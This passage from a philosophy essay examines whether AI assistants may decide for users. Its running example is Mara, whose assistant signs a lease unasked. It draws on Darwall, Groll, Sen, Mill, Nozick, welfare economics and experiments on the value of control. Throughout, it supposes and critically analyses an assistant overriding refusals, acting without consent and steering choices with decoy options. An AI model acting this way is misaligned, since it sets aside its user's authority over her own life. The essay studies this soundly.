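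Carl needs the same tube and also refuses, but he has never been competent. He is confused about where he is and believes conspiracy theories about his doctor. The person who decides for him may still call off the operation because he so clearly doesn't want it. Forcing it on him might do him more harm than the tube would do good, and perhaps getting his way is itself good for him. His will is then "substantially decisive" because it outweighs everything on the other side, but it counts only as part of his good. Neither man has the operation, in both cases because he didn't want it, but only Bob's wish counted as a decision.

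It follows that someone can do what a competent person wants, because she wants it, and still fail to respect her. An assistant might include Mara's wishes in its forecast of her well-being and give them enormous weight. It drops any flat she dislikes, and for years she notices nothing wrong. But if a large enough forecast benefit would make it sign for a flat she had refused, it has been treating her all along as the surrogate treats Carl. Engineers could build this assistant or one that would not override her refusal for any forecast benefit, and they could tell the two apart by raising the forecast benefit until one stopped obeying her.

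In version 4, however, Mara has not refused the flat, because she has never heard of it. Many definitions of paternalism require acting against a person's will, so they seem not to cover her case. Groll gives a parallel case in which Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. It has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might do this, so he has no will for her to oppose, yet she acts paternalistically. Defenders of the usual definitions can appeal to what Ernest would have said if asked, and Groll allows that some such repair may work. He then changes the story so that Ernest does want her help, but Sabina pays without considering his wishes. Her act now matches his will only by luck, and her attitude is no better. An assistant that only checked for refusals would make Sabina's mistake every time it acted before Mara had heard of a decision. Picking the flat she would have picked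 would not correct the mistake, because her will would still have played no part in the decision.

Van Oosterum groups Groll with David Enoch and Parry as defenders of an "exclusionary strategy", because they object to paternalism by excluding some reasons from the paternalist's consideration. A view based on well-being can use this strategy too. Groll leaves open whether people ultimately have this authority because of the good it does, as Mill might have said. For example, a hospital could forbid its doctors to weigh refusals because doctors who weigh them make too many mistakes. That justification weakens as the decision-maker becomes more reliable, so it gives Mara least protection against an assistant like hers. Darwall avoids this problem because he does not think the authority rests on its good effects.

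### How far the claim extends

Darwall says that people may demand to make their own choices "within certain limits", but his article does not specify the limits. One obvious limit is that the choice has to be Mara's to make, so she cannot demand to sell a house she owns jointly with her brother. Another is that she has to be competent.

An exception for people who lack competence could become very broad if competence were measured against a machine's. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, avoid this by requiring only a sufficient capacity for self-determination. Every adult above that threshold has the full right to self-determination, and those below it are entitled to take part in governing their lives as far as they can. On this view, the assistant's superior skill makes no difference to Mara's standing. Groll's own view protects her less clearly,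 because he thinks that problems with explaining the wrong in terms of authority lead to an account based on sound judgement. That account protects Mara if sound judgement also requires only a sufficient level of ability, but not if the better judge always prevails.

How serious a violation is also depends on the importance of the decision. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow a contrast from Charles Taylor, who considers an attack on religious freedom grave and a red light hardly a violation at all. Deciding Mara's treatment or job for her would be near the grave end. If the assistant swapped one index fund for a nearly identical one without asking her, she would have a small complaint at most.

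Laitinen and Sahlgren also think that a weightier duty can override the duty to respect autonomy. They list four conditions that benevolent paternalism must meet at the very least:

- without interference, the person would suffer a substantial and preventable harm or lose a benefit;
- the interference is highly likely to prevent this;
- its benefits outweigh its risks;
- no less restrictive interference would do.

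A reliable assistant would meet the first three conditions far more often than any human helper, since a missed opportunity counts as a lost benefit. Almost everything then depends on the fourth, which requires the mildest method that works. Signing the lease unasked fails it, because the assistant could have told Mara about the flat. If it tells her and she competently refuses, however, going behind her back might become the mildest method that works, and all four conditions would be met. Laitinen and Sahlgren present the conditions as minimum requirements, so meeting them is not enough to permit the intervention. An assistant programmed to treat them as sufficient would leave Mara with very little authority over important matters.

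Mara cannot be the only one to set the limits of her authority, or she could extend it over her brother's affairs just by saying so. If the assistant set them, it would be judging when her judgement may stand, and so would indirectly replace her judgement with its own. Under Darwall's wider theory, neither of them sets the limits. Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, describes the theory as a form of contractualism, on which people may make only those demands of one another that no one could reasonably reject. A limit on Mara's authority therefore has to be one that she and others could accept as equals. This rules out a private calculation by the assistant, but it does not settle what to do when someone must sign the lease. For that, people need public rules made in advance, like the legal tests for when a patient can refuse treatment.

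### Korsgaard's objection that the standpoint is optional

Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, considers Darwall's idea of a second-personal reason a real advance in moral philosophy. The idea captures what is added when people owe something to a person. They have duties concerning great paintings, for example, but owe the paintings nothing.

Korsgaard disagrees with Darwall about where this authority comes from. In a 2006 book on the subject, Darwall argued that people discover their autonomy of the will only by making demands on one another and responding to them. Korsgaard believes that answering to oneself comes first. A person who notices that she is tempted to do something can ask whether she should, and in settling the question she gives herself a command for which she is accountable to herself. When Mara tells her brother to leave her savings alone, she assumes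 that he can obligate himself to comply. If he couldn't, she might frighten him into complying, but she could not obligate him. The capacity to obligate oneself therefore seems more basic than the capacity to obligate others.

Korsgaard also asks why anyone has to take part in making demands. Darwall describes a "naive practical reasoner", who treats his desires as perceptions of what is valuable and acts to bring about valuable states of the world. Darwall thinks this reasoner is mistaken about reasons but intelligible. He admits that not taking part in making demands is coherent, though psychologically very hard, and observes that even Stalin felt resentment and rationalized his conduct. Korsgaard says that if only psychology leads people to take part, someone who didn't might never discover that he is autonomous. Taking part might not teach him to see others as equals either, since a commander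 and a soldier could make and accept demands on the shared belief that rank in itself warrants obedience.

In the book, Darwall answers that anyone who stays outside misses reasons that exist anyway, which others can confirm from a more comprehensive point of view. He adds that no one confers equal dignity on a person, and no amount of disrespect can remove it. Pauer-Studer quotes a further answer from Darwall's *Reply to Korsgaard, Wallace, and Watson* (2007), where he accepts that a formal principle like the categorical imperative has to govern moral reasoning, because people could not otherwise be responsible for reaching its conclusions. Pauer-Studer wonders how much now separates Darwall from Korsgaard. The categorical imperative already requires a lone deliberator to consider what others could consent to, and it can hardly matter whether she consults them in her head or in conversation.

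Pauer-Studer seems right where others' treatment of Mara is concerned, because both Darwall and Korsgaard would condemn the unasked takeover. Darwall's answers would not persuade the naive reasoner, and to that extent Korsgaard's objection survives. But Mara's claim against him does not depend on persuading him, just as a thief who sees no point in property still wrongs the people he robs.

The naive reasoner closely resembles an assistant that works out which flat is best and signs for it. But the naive reasoner is a human being who could learn to recognize a demand, and it is far from obvious that the assistant could.

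### Whether an AI can disrespect anyone

Darwall holds that it makes sense to address a demand only to someone who can accept it and act on it. To hold someone responsible, people must suppose that he could hold himself responsible. An assistant may stop when Mara says "stop", but a treadmill also stops when she presses its red button. If the assistant cannot grasp that she has the authority to stop it, her word works only as a control, like the button, because the assistant does not recognize it as a claim. In that case, it seems that the assistant cannot disrespect her, even if it signs leases for her.

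Laitinen and Sahlgren accept this conclusion. They think AI systems are not moral agents, at least for now, and so have no duties and cannot respect or disrespect anyone. The philosopher Susienka agreed in 2026, arguing that newer and more independent AI agents give no reason to think otherwise. But Laitinen and Sahlgren think moral standards still apply to AI systems, unlike to rivers. A clock has no duty to show the time, but it ought to be such that people can read the time from it, and a clock that fails is defective. Laitinen and Sahlgren call such standards "ought-to-be norms". To find the ones that apply to an AI system, they ask what a moral agent in its place would owe to the people it affects, and require the system to function accordingly. A human ought not to interfere with Mara's decisions about what is best for her, so an assistant ought to be such that it does not interfere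 with them. The norms don't always match human duties exactly, since a human need not sacrifice herself for others, for example, whereas a machine presumably has no right to preserve itself.

The duties fall on people. Clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, and sellers ought to warn customers about unreliable ones. Responsibility for AI systems similarly falls on engineers, salespeople, maintenance staff, legislators and users.

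On this approach, the unasked takeover still should not have happened, but who wronged Mara, if anyone, depends on why the software acted as it did. If the company designed the assistant to act unasked whenever its forecasts were good enough, then people at the company decided that their customers' judgement could be set aside. Those people can understand Mara's objection and answer for what they did, and they have disrespected every customer who received the product, including those whose leases it never touched. If the takeover instead resulted from a fault that no careful engineer could have foreseen, it was an accident. The assistant was still defective, and the company may owe Mara repairs and compensation, but nobody disregarded her authority. Many people would still feel wronged by the assistant, but on this view that feeling would be misplaced.

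Counting users among those responsible is awkward here, because the user is Mara. Laitinen and Sahlgren, following John Danaher, stress that people keep some control over whether and how they use AI assistants, and that treating them as helpless would also be disrespectful. That point is fair when Mara can see what the assistant is doing. In version 4 she learns about the lease only after it is signed, so the people who could have prevented it are those who built and sold the assistant.

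### Susienka on decisions that are correct

Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) considers people who hand over decisions that they owe to somebody else. Judges owe defendants, and doctors owe patients, what Darwall called "recognition respect", the respect due to someone simply as a person. Susienka argues that when a decision will alter a life, this respect requires a human being to adopt the decision as her own, aware of what it will mean for the particular defendant or patient. She calls this bearing the moral weight. An AI system cannot bear that weight because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. An official who merely reads out the system's conclusion does not bear it either.

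Susienka believes the failure degrades the patient's dignity even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion. Her objection therefore differs from the familiar worry that no one will answer for an AI's mistakes, because it applies even when the AI makes none. She thinks the failure also degrades those who hand over the decisions, because they stop exercising their moral capacities and lose the sense of being responsible for their society. She concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which ones. Having a person approve the output may not be enough. Susienka doubts that supervisors would often overrule the system, and she cites Karen Yeung's warning that they could become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for systems they only partly control.

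Susienka argues in part that an AI reasons from statistics and so treats people as kinds. Responding to an earlier version of this complaint, Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that generalizing is unavoidable, and that it is compatible with treating people as individuals when the information captures the morally relevant facts in enough detail. Their position is more convincing, since a good oncologist also reasons from survival rates. Susienka's stronger argument concerns who takes responsibility, and it does not depend on how the system reaches its results.

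That part of Susienka's argument is most convincing when the AI is only as accurate as the experts. If it is more accurate, a patient might reasonably prefer its diagnosis to a worse one from a doctor who feels the gravity of it. Susienka allows for such compromises, and would let a defendant who expects prejudice from human judges have an AI judge instead. Unlike Kant, she holds that good results may sometimes justify a loss of dignity.

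Her argument also differs in subject from Darwall's. Judges and doctors decide about other people, whereas the choice of a job, a flat, an investment or a treatment was Mara's own. A right to a human decision would give her a say over whether software alone may judge her fit for surgery or reject her insurance claim, but it would not give her the right to decide for herself. If a conscientious human agent had thought hard about which flat to choose and then signed the lease without consulting her, he would have borne the moral weight of the decision, but Mara could still demand to know why he hadn't asked her.

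## Agency as a means to well-being or a part of it

Mara complains that nobody asked her. A defender of the welfare-based view can support this complaint only if being left out made her life worse. Whether it did depends on what makes a life go well, and theories of well-being disagree about the role of agency. Choosing for herself could cause something else that is good for Mara, such as pleasure, or it could itself be part of what is good for her. Or happiness might count as good for her only if it reflects her own judgement.

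### Where agency enters each theory

Hedonists hold that agency can only be a means to well-being. If Mara enjoys running her own life, the enjoyment is good for her, but she could feel in charge without being in charge. An assistant could show her one good flat beside three that it had picked for their obvious faults, and let her think the choice was her own. A hedonist would not count this as bad for her, provided she never found out.

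Desire theorists do object if Mara wants to choose her own home, because that desire goes unsatisfied even if she never learns who really chose. On this theory, agency is a component of her good, but only because she wants it and only as much as she does. If flat-hunting bores her and she does not care who chooses, she loses nothing. Many desire theorists count only the desires she would have if she were well informed, and some exclude desires that other people have planted in her. On those versions, agency is also a condition of her good, because satisfying a desire does Mara good only if the desire is her own.

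An objective list can make agency a component of everyone's good. James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) lists accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations and what he calls the components of human existence, which include choosing one's own course through life. Griffin reached his list by asking what people want once they understand what they would be getting, so his view falls between desire theories and list theories. He also thought that some values are discontinuous, meaning that enough of one can outrank any amount of another. A theorist who ranked autonomy this way could refuse to trade Mara's control over the course of her life for any number of better flats, without appealing to dignity. But the refusal would still rest on what is good for her, so the ranking would not rule out the assistant blocking her restaurant investment today if that preserved more of her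 autonomy later.

L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), identifies well-being with authentic happiness. Happiness in his sense is a person's satisfaction with her life, in both feeling and judgment. It is authentic if it is informed, meaning that it would survive the correction of her false beliefs, and autonomous, meaning that the values by which she judges her life are her own and not the result of manipulation or conditioning. Sumner's account therefore requires Mara to exercise agency in judging her life, but not to have made the decisions she is satisfied with. If she knows that the assistant chose the flat and is glad of it by her own standards, Sumner's account implies no loss of well-being.

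Raibley's *Values, Agency, and Welfare* defends a view on which more depends on what the person does. On this view, a person benefits from realizing goals, activities and relationships she strongly and stably identifies with, and her life must be active and engaged to go well. Suppose Mara identifies with being a good accountant. An assistant would help her realize that value by finding her a better accounting job, but not by doing the accounts for her.

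### Mill's two arguments

Mill calls individuality "one of the elements of well-being" in the title of the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). In that chapter, he mixes an argument about knowledge with an argument about development.

According to the argument about knowledge, people who choose for others usually choose badly because they don't know enough about them. Mill remarks that a man can't get a coat or boots that fit unless someone makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is harder to fit than a coat. The same way of living can keep one person's faculties in good order and crush another's. In chapter 4, he states the premise that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.

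According to the argument about development, choosing is good for a person even when someone else could have chosen equally well. A person who plans her own life has to observe, foresee, gather what she needs for a decision, make it, and keep to it. Mill compares these powers to muscles, which improve only with use.

The argument about knowledge fails in Mara's case, because the example assumes that her assistant knows better than she does and can fit its choices to her. Mill was writing against custom and public opinion, which push everyone to live the same way, whereas an assistant that knew each of its clients well would give them different lives. He gives three reasons for not simply following other people's experience. It may be too narrow or wrongly interpreted, it may be sound but unsuited to the person, and even when it is sound and suitable, conforming to it merely as custom develops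 nothing in her. Only the third reason still applies if the assistant is as good as the example assumes.

Mill grants that someone might be "guided in some good path" without using any of these faculties, but asks what that person's comparative worth as a human being would be. He also imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try cases and say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the stunted people of his own day for these machines.

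It is less clear how much of the takeover this argument counts against. If the point is to keep her faculties fit, Mara could exercise them on chess and bookkeeping while the assistant handled her lease. Mill would answer that people use these faculties exactly in proportion to how much of their conduct they settle by their own judgement. That is plausible for firmness and self-control, which nobody can practise without something at stake, but less plausible for observation and reasoning. Mill also doesn't object to good advice. He thinks ordinary people can knowingly be led to wise things, and that the wise may claim only the freedom to point out the way. One reason he gives for this limit is that power over others corrupts the person who holds it, but a reliable assistant might not be corrupted. His other reason is that compulsion stunts everybody else, which it would still do if the assistant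 were reliable.

A deeper difficulty is that "worth as a human being" is not obviously the same as well-being. An accountant who never developed her judgement might be less admirable without being worse off. Mill tries to connect the two by calling individuality one of the principal ingredients of happiness and claiming that people who develop it become more valuable to themselves. But he professed hedonism, and a hedonist can accept this only if people with developed faculties enjoy their lives more, which some don't. The argument is stronger if exercising judgement is good for people whether or not they enjoy it, which makes it an argument for something like Griffin's list.

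### Nozick's machines

Robert Nozick tested hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment about a machine that can give you any experiences you like. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to use the machine. He suggested that people want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality nobody has manufactured.

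People's refusal to enter the experience machine is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also dislike giving up the life they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, about half chose to stay.

The tank is also a poor model of Mara's situation, since her flat, her salary and her mended knee would all be real. Nozick's less famous "result machine", which produces in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself, comes closer. Suppose Mara would have spent four years turning the yard behind her building into a garden. The machine produces the same garden overnight, including the pear tree she would have planted in the wrong place. Nobody is deceived and the garden is the same, but Mara did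 not make it. Nozick was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them.

Some welfare theories can count this loss. A list theorist can say that Mara has a garden but not the accomplishment of having made one. A desire theorist can distinguish wanting a garden from wanting to make one, and Raibley can draw a similar distinction about her values. A hedonist can count only the lost pleasure of digging, and would find no loss if an experience machine supplied the memories. Sumner, too, would find no loss if Mara knew what the machine had done and was just as satisfied with her life. The result machine is therefore an objection to some theories of well-being, not to the welfare-based view as a whole.

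The result machine also differs from the assistant because it acts for Mara but follows the choices she would have made. The assistant chooses for her and leaves her to do most things herself, such as going to work, doing her exercises and living in the flat. People who recoil from the ready-made garden may be thinking of effort and achievement, in which case we can learn little from their reaction about who should choose the physiotherapist. A welfare theorist who objects to the assistant needs to value setting the direction of one's life, as Griffin does. That value applies much more plausibly to choosing a career than to choosing a lease.

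### The contented deferrer

Suppose Mara likes delegating so much that she delegates everything. Ten years later the assistant decides what she eats, whom she sees and when she changes jobs. She could take back any of these decisions but never wants to. She is healthy, well paid and content. The theories differ on whether she is worse off for having stopped deciding.

| Theory | Is Mara worse off for not deciding? |
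|---|---|
| Hedonism | No, if she enjoys her life at least as much |
| Desire satisfaction | Only if she wants to decide, or would want to if well informed |
| Raibley's values-based approach | Yes, if she still identifies with activities she has given up |
| Authentic happiness | No, if her satisfaction is informed and the values behind it are her own |
| Objective list with autonomy on it | Yes, though other goods may make up for it |

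A common reply is that Mara's contentment doesn't count because dependence produced it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, illustrates the problem behind this reply with a well-known example of a disabled man who has come to terms with being unable to move about freely and takes pleasure in small mercies. Measures of his happiness, desires or choices will all miss what he lacks. Mara may likewise have stopped missing the ability to run her life. Unlike him, she can regain what she lost by having her decisions back, but that does her little good if she has forgotten how to make them.

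In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe how a person might get into this state. In what they call an autonomy situation, an AI system comes to make a user's decisions, or shapes them without the user noticing. They think the harm lies in the pattern that builds up over many exchanges, each of which may look appropriate. They offer a classification for designers and no data on how often this happens, but the pattern would fit Mara's ten years well.

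On Sumner's theory, whether Mara's contentment counts as well-being then depends on whether her values are still her own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the leading account of authenticity comes from Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who hold that a desire is authentic if the person endorses it on reflection. Mara endorses her wish to defer. Critics object that outside influences may also have produced the endorsement, which they call the problem of origins. But if any outside influence made an endorsement inauthentic, nobody's would be authentic, including that of a woman whose parents taught her to be independent. Anyone who dismisses Mara's contentment therefore has to explain what was wrong with the particular influence on her.

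Ten years of deferring may have removed her ability to judge the alternative. She could test this by making her own decisions for a year, with advice, and then choosing again. If she went back to the assistant after recently living both ways, it would be hard to attribute her contentment to dependence alone. If she could not get through the year, her satisfaction would be poor evidence, because the arrangement would have left her unable to live the life she was comparing it with. The test is rough because the first months would be unpleasant for anyone out of practice.

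Asking about Mara's goals instead of her happiness would not avoid the difficulty. *Agency goals, adaptation and capability sets* argues that conditioning affects people's goals just as it affects their contentment, and illustrates this with survey data on the educational and career ambitions of young people in Britain. After ten years Mara may have only modest goals, which the assistant can easily meet.

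These doubts don't apply to a woman of thirty-six who, clear-headed and well aware of what she is doing, defers to the assistant because she would rather give her attention to swimming and her friends. She is satisfied with her life and never changes her mind. Sumner has to call her well off, whether or not her life is autonomous, because he asks only whether her verdict on it is informed and her own. A list theorist must tell her that she lacks something she has considered and doesn't want, and here that judgement is difficult to believe. It could also lead to its own form of paternalism, in which the assistant makes her decide things herself for her own good.

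### Sen's two aspects of a person

Mara may also care about things other than how well her own life goes. In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1985 as *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen distinguished a well-being aspect of persons from an agency aspect and held that neither can be reduced to the other. He uses "agency" in a broader sense than the one defined earlier, to cover a person's pursuit of whatever goals she values and has reason to value, including goals that have nothing to do with her own life.

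A person's agency and well-being can move in opposite directions. In *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, Alkire (2008) describes someone who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter, which advances her goals but leaves her tired and anxious. Sen's example, from *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), is a doctor who would gladly sacrifice comfort to work in a very poor country but cannot afford to go. When his income rises, he has more freedom of every kind, but he uses it to go and his well-being falls.

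Suppose Mara wants to turn down the larger company and take a worse-paid job near her brother, who is in debt and needs help. An assistant that pursued her well-being would accept the larger company's offer, while one that pursued her goals would find her work near him. The original assumption was that in ten years she would judge the assistant's choices to be better, which could mean either better for her well-being or better for achieving her goals. She might agree that the job at the larger company had been better for her and still say that she had wanted to do something else.

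Welfare theorists can count part of what is at stake, namely the well-being of Mara's brother and the effect on Mara of having failed him. Alkire quotes Sen's view that, for an integrated person, success or failure in her goals will probably affect her well-being too. Desire theorists can also say that helping her brother is good for Mara because she wants to do it. But then every sacrifice a person wants to make benefits her, and it becomes hard to see how anyone could knowingly sacrifice her own good. Raibley acknowledges that the values-based approach faces a similar objection. A welfare theorist must either define a person's good so broadly that it leaves no room for self-sacrifice, or admit that Mara can have a stake in a decision beyond its effect on her well-being.

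In a passage quoted by Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, Sen says a person's "effective freedom" is intact when others make decisions for her, as long as they do what she would choose and do it because she would choose it. Keleher gives the example of a person who would choose chocolate cake. If a friend bakes it for that reason, her effective freedom grows. If the friend bakes it by mistake, she gets what she wanted but her effective freedom does not grow. If the friend wrongly thinks she would choose tiramisu and makes that, she may enjoy it even more than the cake, but this improves only her well-being, not her effective freedom.

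By this standard, a result machine that acted on Mara's wishes would leave her effective freedom untouched. The assistant usually would not, because it is useful precisely where its choices differ from hers. If Mara asked it to find whatever she will later judge best, her request is a good defense of the delegation. That defense is unavailable if the assistant takes over without being asked.

Getting what one would have chosen isn't always enough. Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* describes a young woman, Natasha, who wants to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians order her to stay in, they plainly violate her freedom. Sen thinks they also violate it if they order her to go out, although she then does what she had planned.

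The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen gave activity too large a role. Pettit (2001) reports that Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of the person, in which people fare well only through their own choice and effort and never because somebody looks after them. Pettit agrees that the charge would be damaging if accurate. Sen's idea of effective freedom partly answers it, since it allows other people to act on a person's behalf. Keleher adds that she would not be freer if she had to decide which postal van carried each of her letters, and Sen counts a peaceful life as an option that people can lose by having too many trivial choices. Mara could reasonably put choosing a broadband contract in the same category as choosing a mail van.

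### Autonomy in a welfare function

In standard consumer theory, a person's welfare depends on what she ends up with. Sen points out that she therefore counts as exactly as well off if every option except her favorite disappears. By this standard, an assistant that hid every flat but the best one would not make Mara any worse off.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, changes the formula so that it can register such losses. He writes the welfare of person *i* as

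W_i(x_i, r_i, s)

where x_i stands for the goods and services she has, r_i for her autonomy-relevant rights, and s for the institutions that govern such things as delegation and manipulation. Rights enter partly because people value their freedom, and partly because satisfying a desire that someone has induced in a person is not worth as much to her as satisfying one she formed herself. Perrier uses the function to restate a classic theorem about markets. Under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a point where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

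Whether people may exchange a right depends on how the model classifies it. Priced rights appear in a person's budget beside ordinary goods, so Mara could sell one, for example by giving up control of her pension investments for lower fees. Assigned and protected rights stay fixed when the model compares outcomes, so people can't trade them for goods. But the model doesn't determine which rights belong in which class. A Kantian could classify Mara's right to refuse surgery as protected, a market enthusiast could classify it as priced, and the theorem would hold either way if its other conditions were met. The protection therefore comes from the institutions, not from the value the welfare function gives the right.

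The function combines rights and goods into a single number. Perrier also assumes that it is continuous, so tiny changes in rights have only tiny effects on welfare. If a right comes in degrees, and more goods would make Mara better off, then more goods can always make up for a small enough loss of that right. A welfare theorist can still hold that no quantity of goods would make up for a larger loss. As an invented example, let Mara's welfare be r + x/(1 + x), where r is her control over her life, from 0 to 1, and x is her quantity of goods. With full control and one unit of goods, her welfare is 1.5. If her control falls to 0.9, she needs 1.5 units of goods to be as well off as before. At 0.7 she needs 4, and at 0.6 she needs 9. At 0.5 no quantity is enough, because goods would have to contribute 1 to her welfare, and x/(1 + x) is always less than 1.

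The same model covers an assistant that acts on Mara's behalf. It chooses whatever scores highest on its own objective, U, which may differ from her welfare, W, by an amount D = U − W. Let *a* be the option the assistant picks and *b* the option that would be best for her. Since the assistant picked *a*, U(a) is at least as large as U(b). Writing U as W + D and rearranging gives

W(b) − W(a) ≤ D(a) − D(b)

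so Mara's loss is at most twice the largest size that D reaches among the available options. If the assistant's objective never differs from her welfare by more than 3 points, she loses at most 6. The calculation requires both to be on a common scale, which nobody knows how to construct for a real person.

An assistant that counted only salary, rent and health would have a large D whenever Mara's control mattered to her welfare, and getting better at finding flats would not reduce it. An assistant with D at zero would leave a decision to Mara whenever making it herself was worth more to her than the improvement the assistant could offer, and would otherwise decide for her, which is all a welfare theorist could ask for. For Groll, even this assistant would treat Mara's will as one consideration to weigh rather than as a decision that settles the matter.

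Perrier considers the objection that autonomy needs no special treatment, because economists can already include it among the things people prefer. He accepts this where preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation. But he argues that autonomy is also a condition under which people form their preferences, much as it is for Sumner. The theorem therefore requires that nobody manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it. Read literally, this would let a company reshape what Mara wants as long as it paid her enough. But the right payment depends on whether it is set by her preferences before the change or after it. She might have refused any sum beforehand but ask for very little afterwards, because the company has taught her to be content.

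## How much people gain from deciding for themselves

Perrier's formula includes autonomy but doesn't specify how much control over their own life is worth to a person, compared with money or health. On the welfare-based view, the case against a takeover depends on that amount. If control is worth little to Mara, she comes out ahead even if the assistant finds her only a slightly better flat, but the more it is worth to her, the better the assistant's choice has to be. Economists have tried to measure the value of control by letting people pay to keep it, and psychologists have compared people who had more control with people who had less.

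### Separating control from its results

Suppose Mara refuses to let a fund manager run her pension. She may believe that she picks better funds, and if that is her only reason, her refusal doesn't show that she values control for itself. To measure the value of control alone, an experimenter has to separate it from the results people expect control to bring.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people value deciding for themselves by having the same people value the same gambles twice. In the first part, a participant called the principal could keep the right to choose a project or give it to another participant, the agent. Whoever held the right picked the project and decided how much costly effort to put into it, with more effort raising the chance of success. The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would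 hand over the decision. At that level, she should have been indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up. Each option was then a gamble with set chances of set payments to both people. In the second part, the principal saw these gambles again with no decision attached, and stated how much guaranteed money each was worth to her.

If control has no value of its own, the two gambles should be worth the same to her. Suppose she values the gamble in which she kept control at 100 points and the other at 115. She would then have required an extra 15 points to give up the decision. Fear of risk can't explain this difference, because both valuations involve the same risks. Her feelings about what the other person earns can't explain it either. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their participants valued decision rights beyond what the rights helped them earn.

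The method works only if the principal named her true point of indifference in the first part. If she miscalculated and demanded too much effort, the mistake would look like a taste for control. The right to choose the project also affected what the agent earned, so some principals may have been paying for power over someone else.

### Betting on oneself

For *The Control Premium* (2012), Owens, Grossman and Fackler ran an experiment in which nobody had power over anyone else's earnings. They recruited 108 people, mostly students, at the University of Delaware and paired them anonymously. In the main version, each participant looked at twenty logic questions for fifteen seconds each. She would later have to answer ten of them, and her partner would have to answer the other ten. After seeing each question, she estimated the chance that the person assigned it would answer correctly, under a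 payment scheme meant to reward honest estimates.

She learned only then about the ten choices that mattered. In each, she chose whether to win $20 if she answered a particular question correctly or if her partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed her two estimates but not the questions, so she had no new information to change her mind. Since the prize was $20 either way, someone who cared only about money would always have picked the option with the higher estimate.

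People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. The participants were overconfident, and their own estimates would have justified betting on themselves 56.3 percent of the time. They did so in 59.9 percent of 813 choices. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess over half, and Owens and colleagues attribute the rest to a preference for control. The gap is wider in the published version of *The Control Premium* (2014), where participants bet on themselves 64.9 percent of the time and their estimates would have justified 56.4 percent. In both versions, participants were willing to give up an average of 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bet to keep control. In the working paper, this came to between $0.62 and $1.19.

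Participants were also less willing to keep control when it cost them more. When their two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, although this was the better bet by their own estimates in only 53.8 percent of cases. When the estimates were more than twenty points apart, they almost always took the better bet. Of the 84 people whose choices Owens and colleagues could analyze individually, 69 behaved as if they would give up control once it cost more than a fixed amount.

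That price varied a lot between people. By the stricter of two methods, it was zero for 45 of the 69, though most of those 45 who faced exact ties always chose to depend on themselves. Another 18 gave up money to depend on themselves, about $3 on average, and 6 gave up money to avoid it. A welfare theorist therefore can't give control the same weight for everyone. If Mara is like the 6 who gave up money to avoid depending on themselves, taking a decision away from her could make her slightly better off.

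The participants may also have bet on themselves because they knew less about their partners. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some participants how confident the partner was, and told others the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how often previous participants had answered his question correctly. With the most information, the preference for control nearly disappeared when all choices were pooled. But this was largely because a few people repeatedly bet against themselves, and the average price each person paid for control went up. Owens and colleagues conclude that the preference does not come from a dislike of unknown odds. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the group with the most information had only 26 people.

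The preference for control can also distort the estimates used to measure it. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* gives two reasons people may overstate their chances. They may prefer a payment that depends on their own performance to an equally good random draw, and they may enjoy saying positive things about themselves. In the Delaware experiment, a higher estimate made it more likely that a participant's payment would depend on her own answer rather than a lottery, so anyone who wanted control had a reason to exaggerate. Some of the desire for control would then look like overconfidence, and the true price people pay for control would be higher than the measured one. Owens and colleagues recognize this problem and call their figure a lower bound.

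A more basic limitation is that the participants made the decision in every round, even when they bet on their partners. They paid to have the result depend on their own answers, not for the right to choose. This is closer to Mara's wish to do her own accounts than to her wish to pick her own home.

In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira used experiments in France and Japan to try to separate three possible motives for wanting control, namely independence from others, enjoyment of power, and self-reliance. In both countries, participants valued control for its own sake, but only self-reliance was a significant motive.

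If that is right, it matters for comparing the versions of Mara's case, because she loses just as much self-reliance when she asks the assistant to choose her flat as when it chooses one unasked. A desire for self-reliance therefore counts equally against both, and can't explain why the unasked choice seems so much worse. A desire for independence could explain it, but people in a short experiment with strangers have little reason to fear for their independence. They might pay much more to protect it if someone were trying to control their lives.

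### What a price for control can show

Economists call the value of control intrinsic when it goes beyond the money or other results that control brings. Philosophers use the word more strictly, to mean that control is good for a person in itself. The experiments don't establish this, because participants who bet on themselves may have looked forward to the satisfaction of winning by their own efforts, or wanted to avoid the annoyance of losing through someone else's mistake. A hedonist would then say that they valued control only for how it made them feel.

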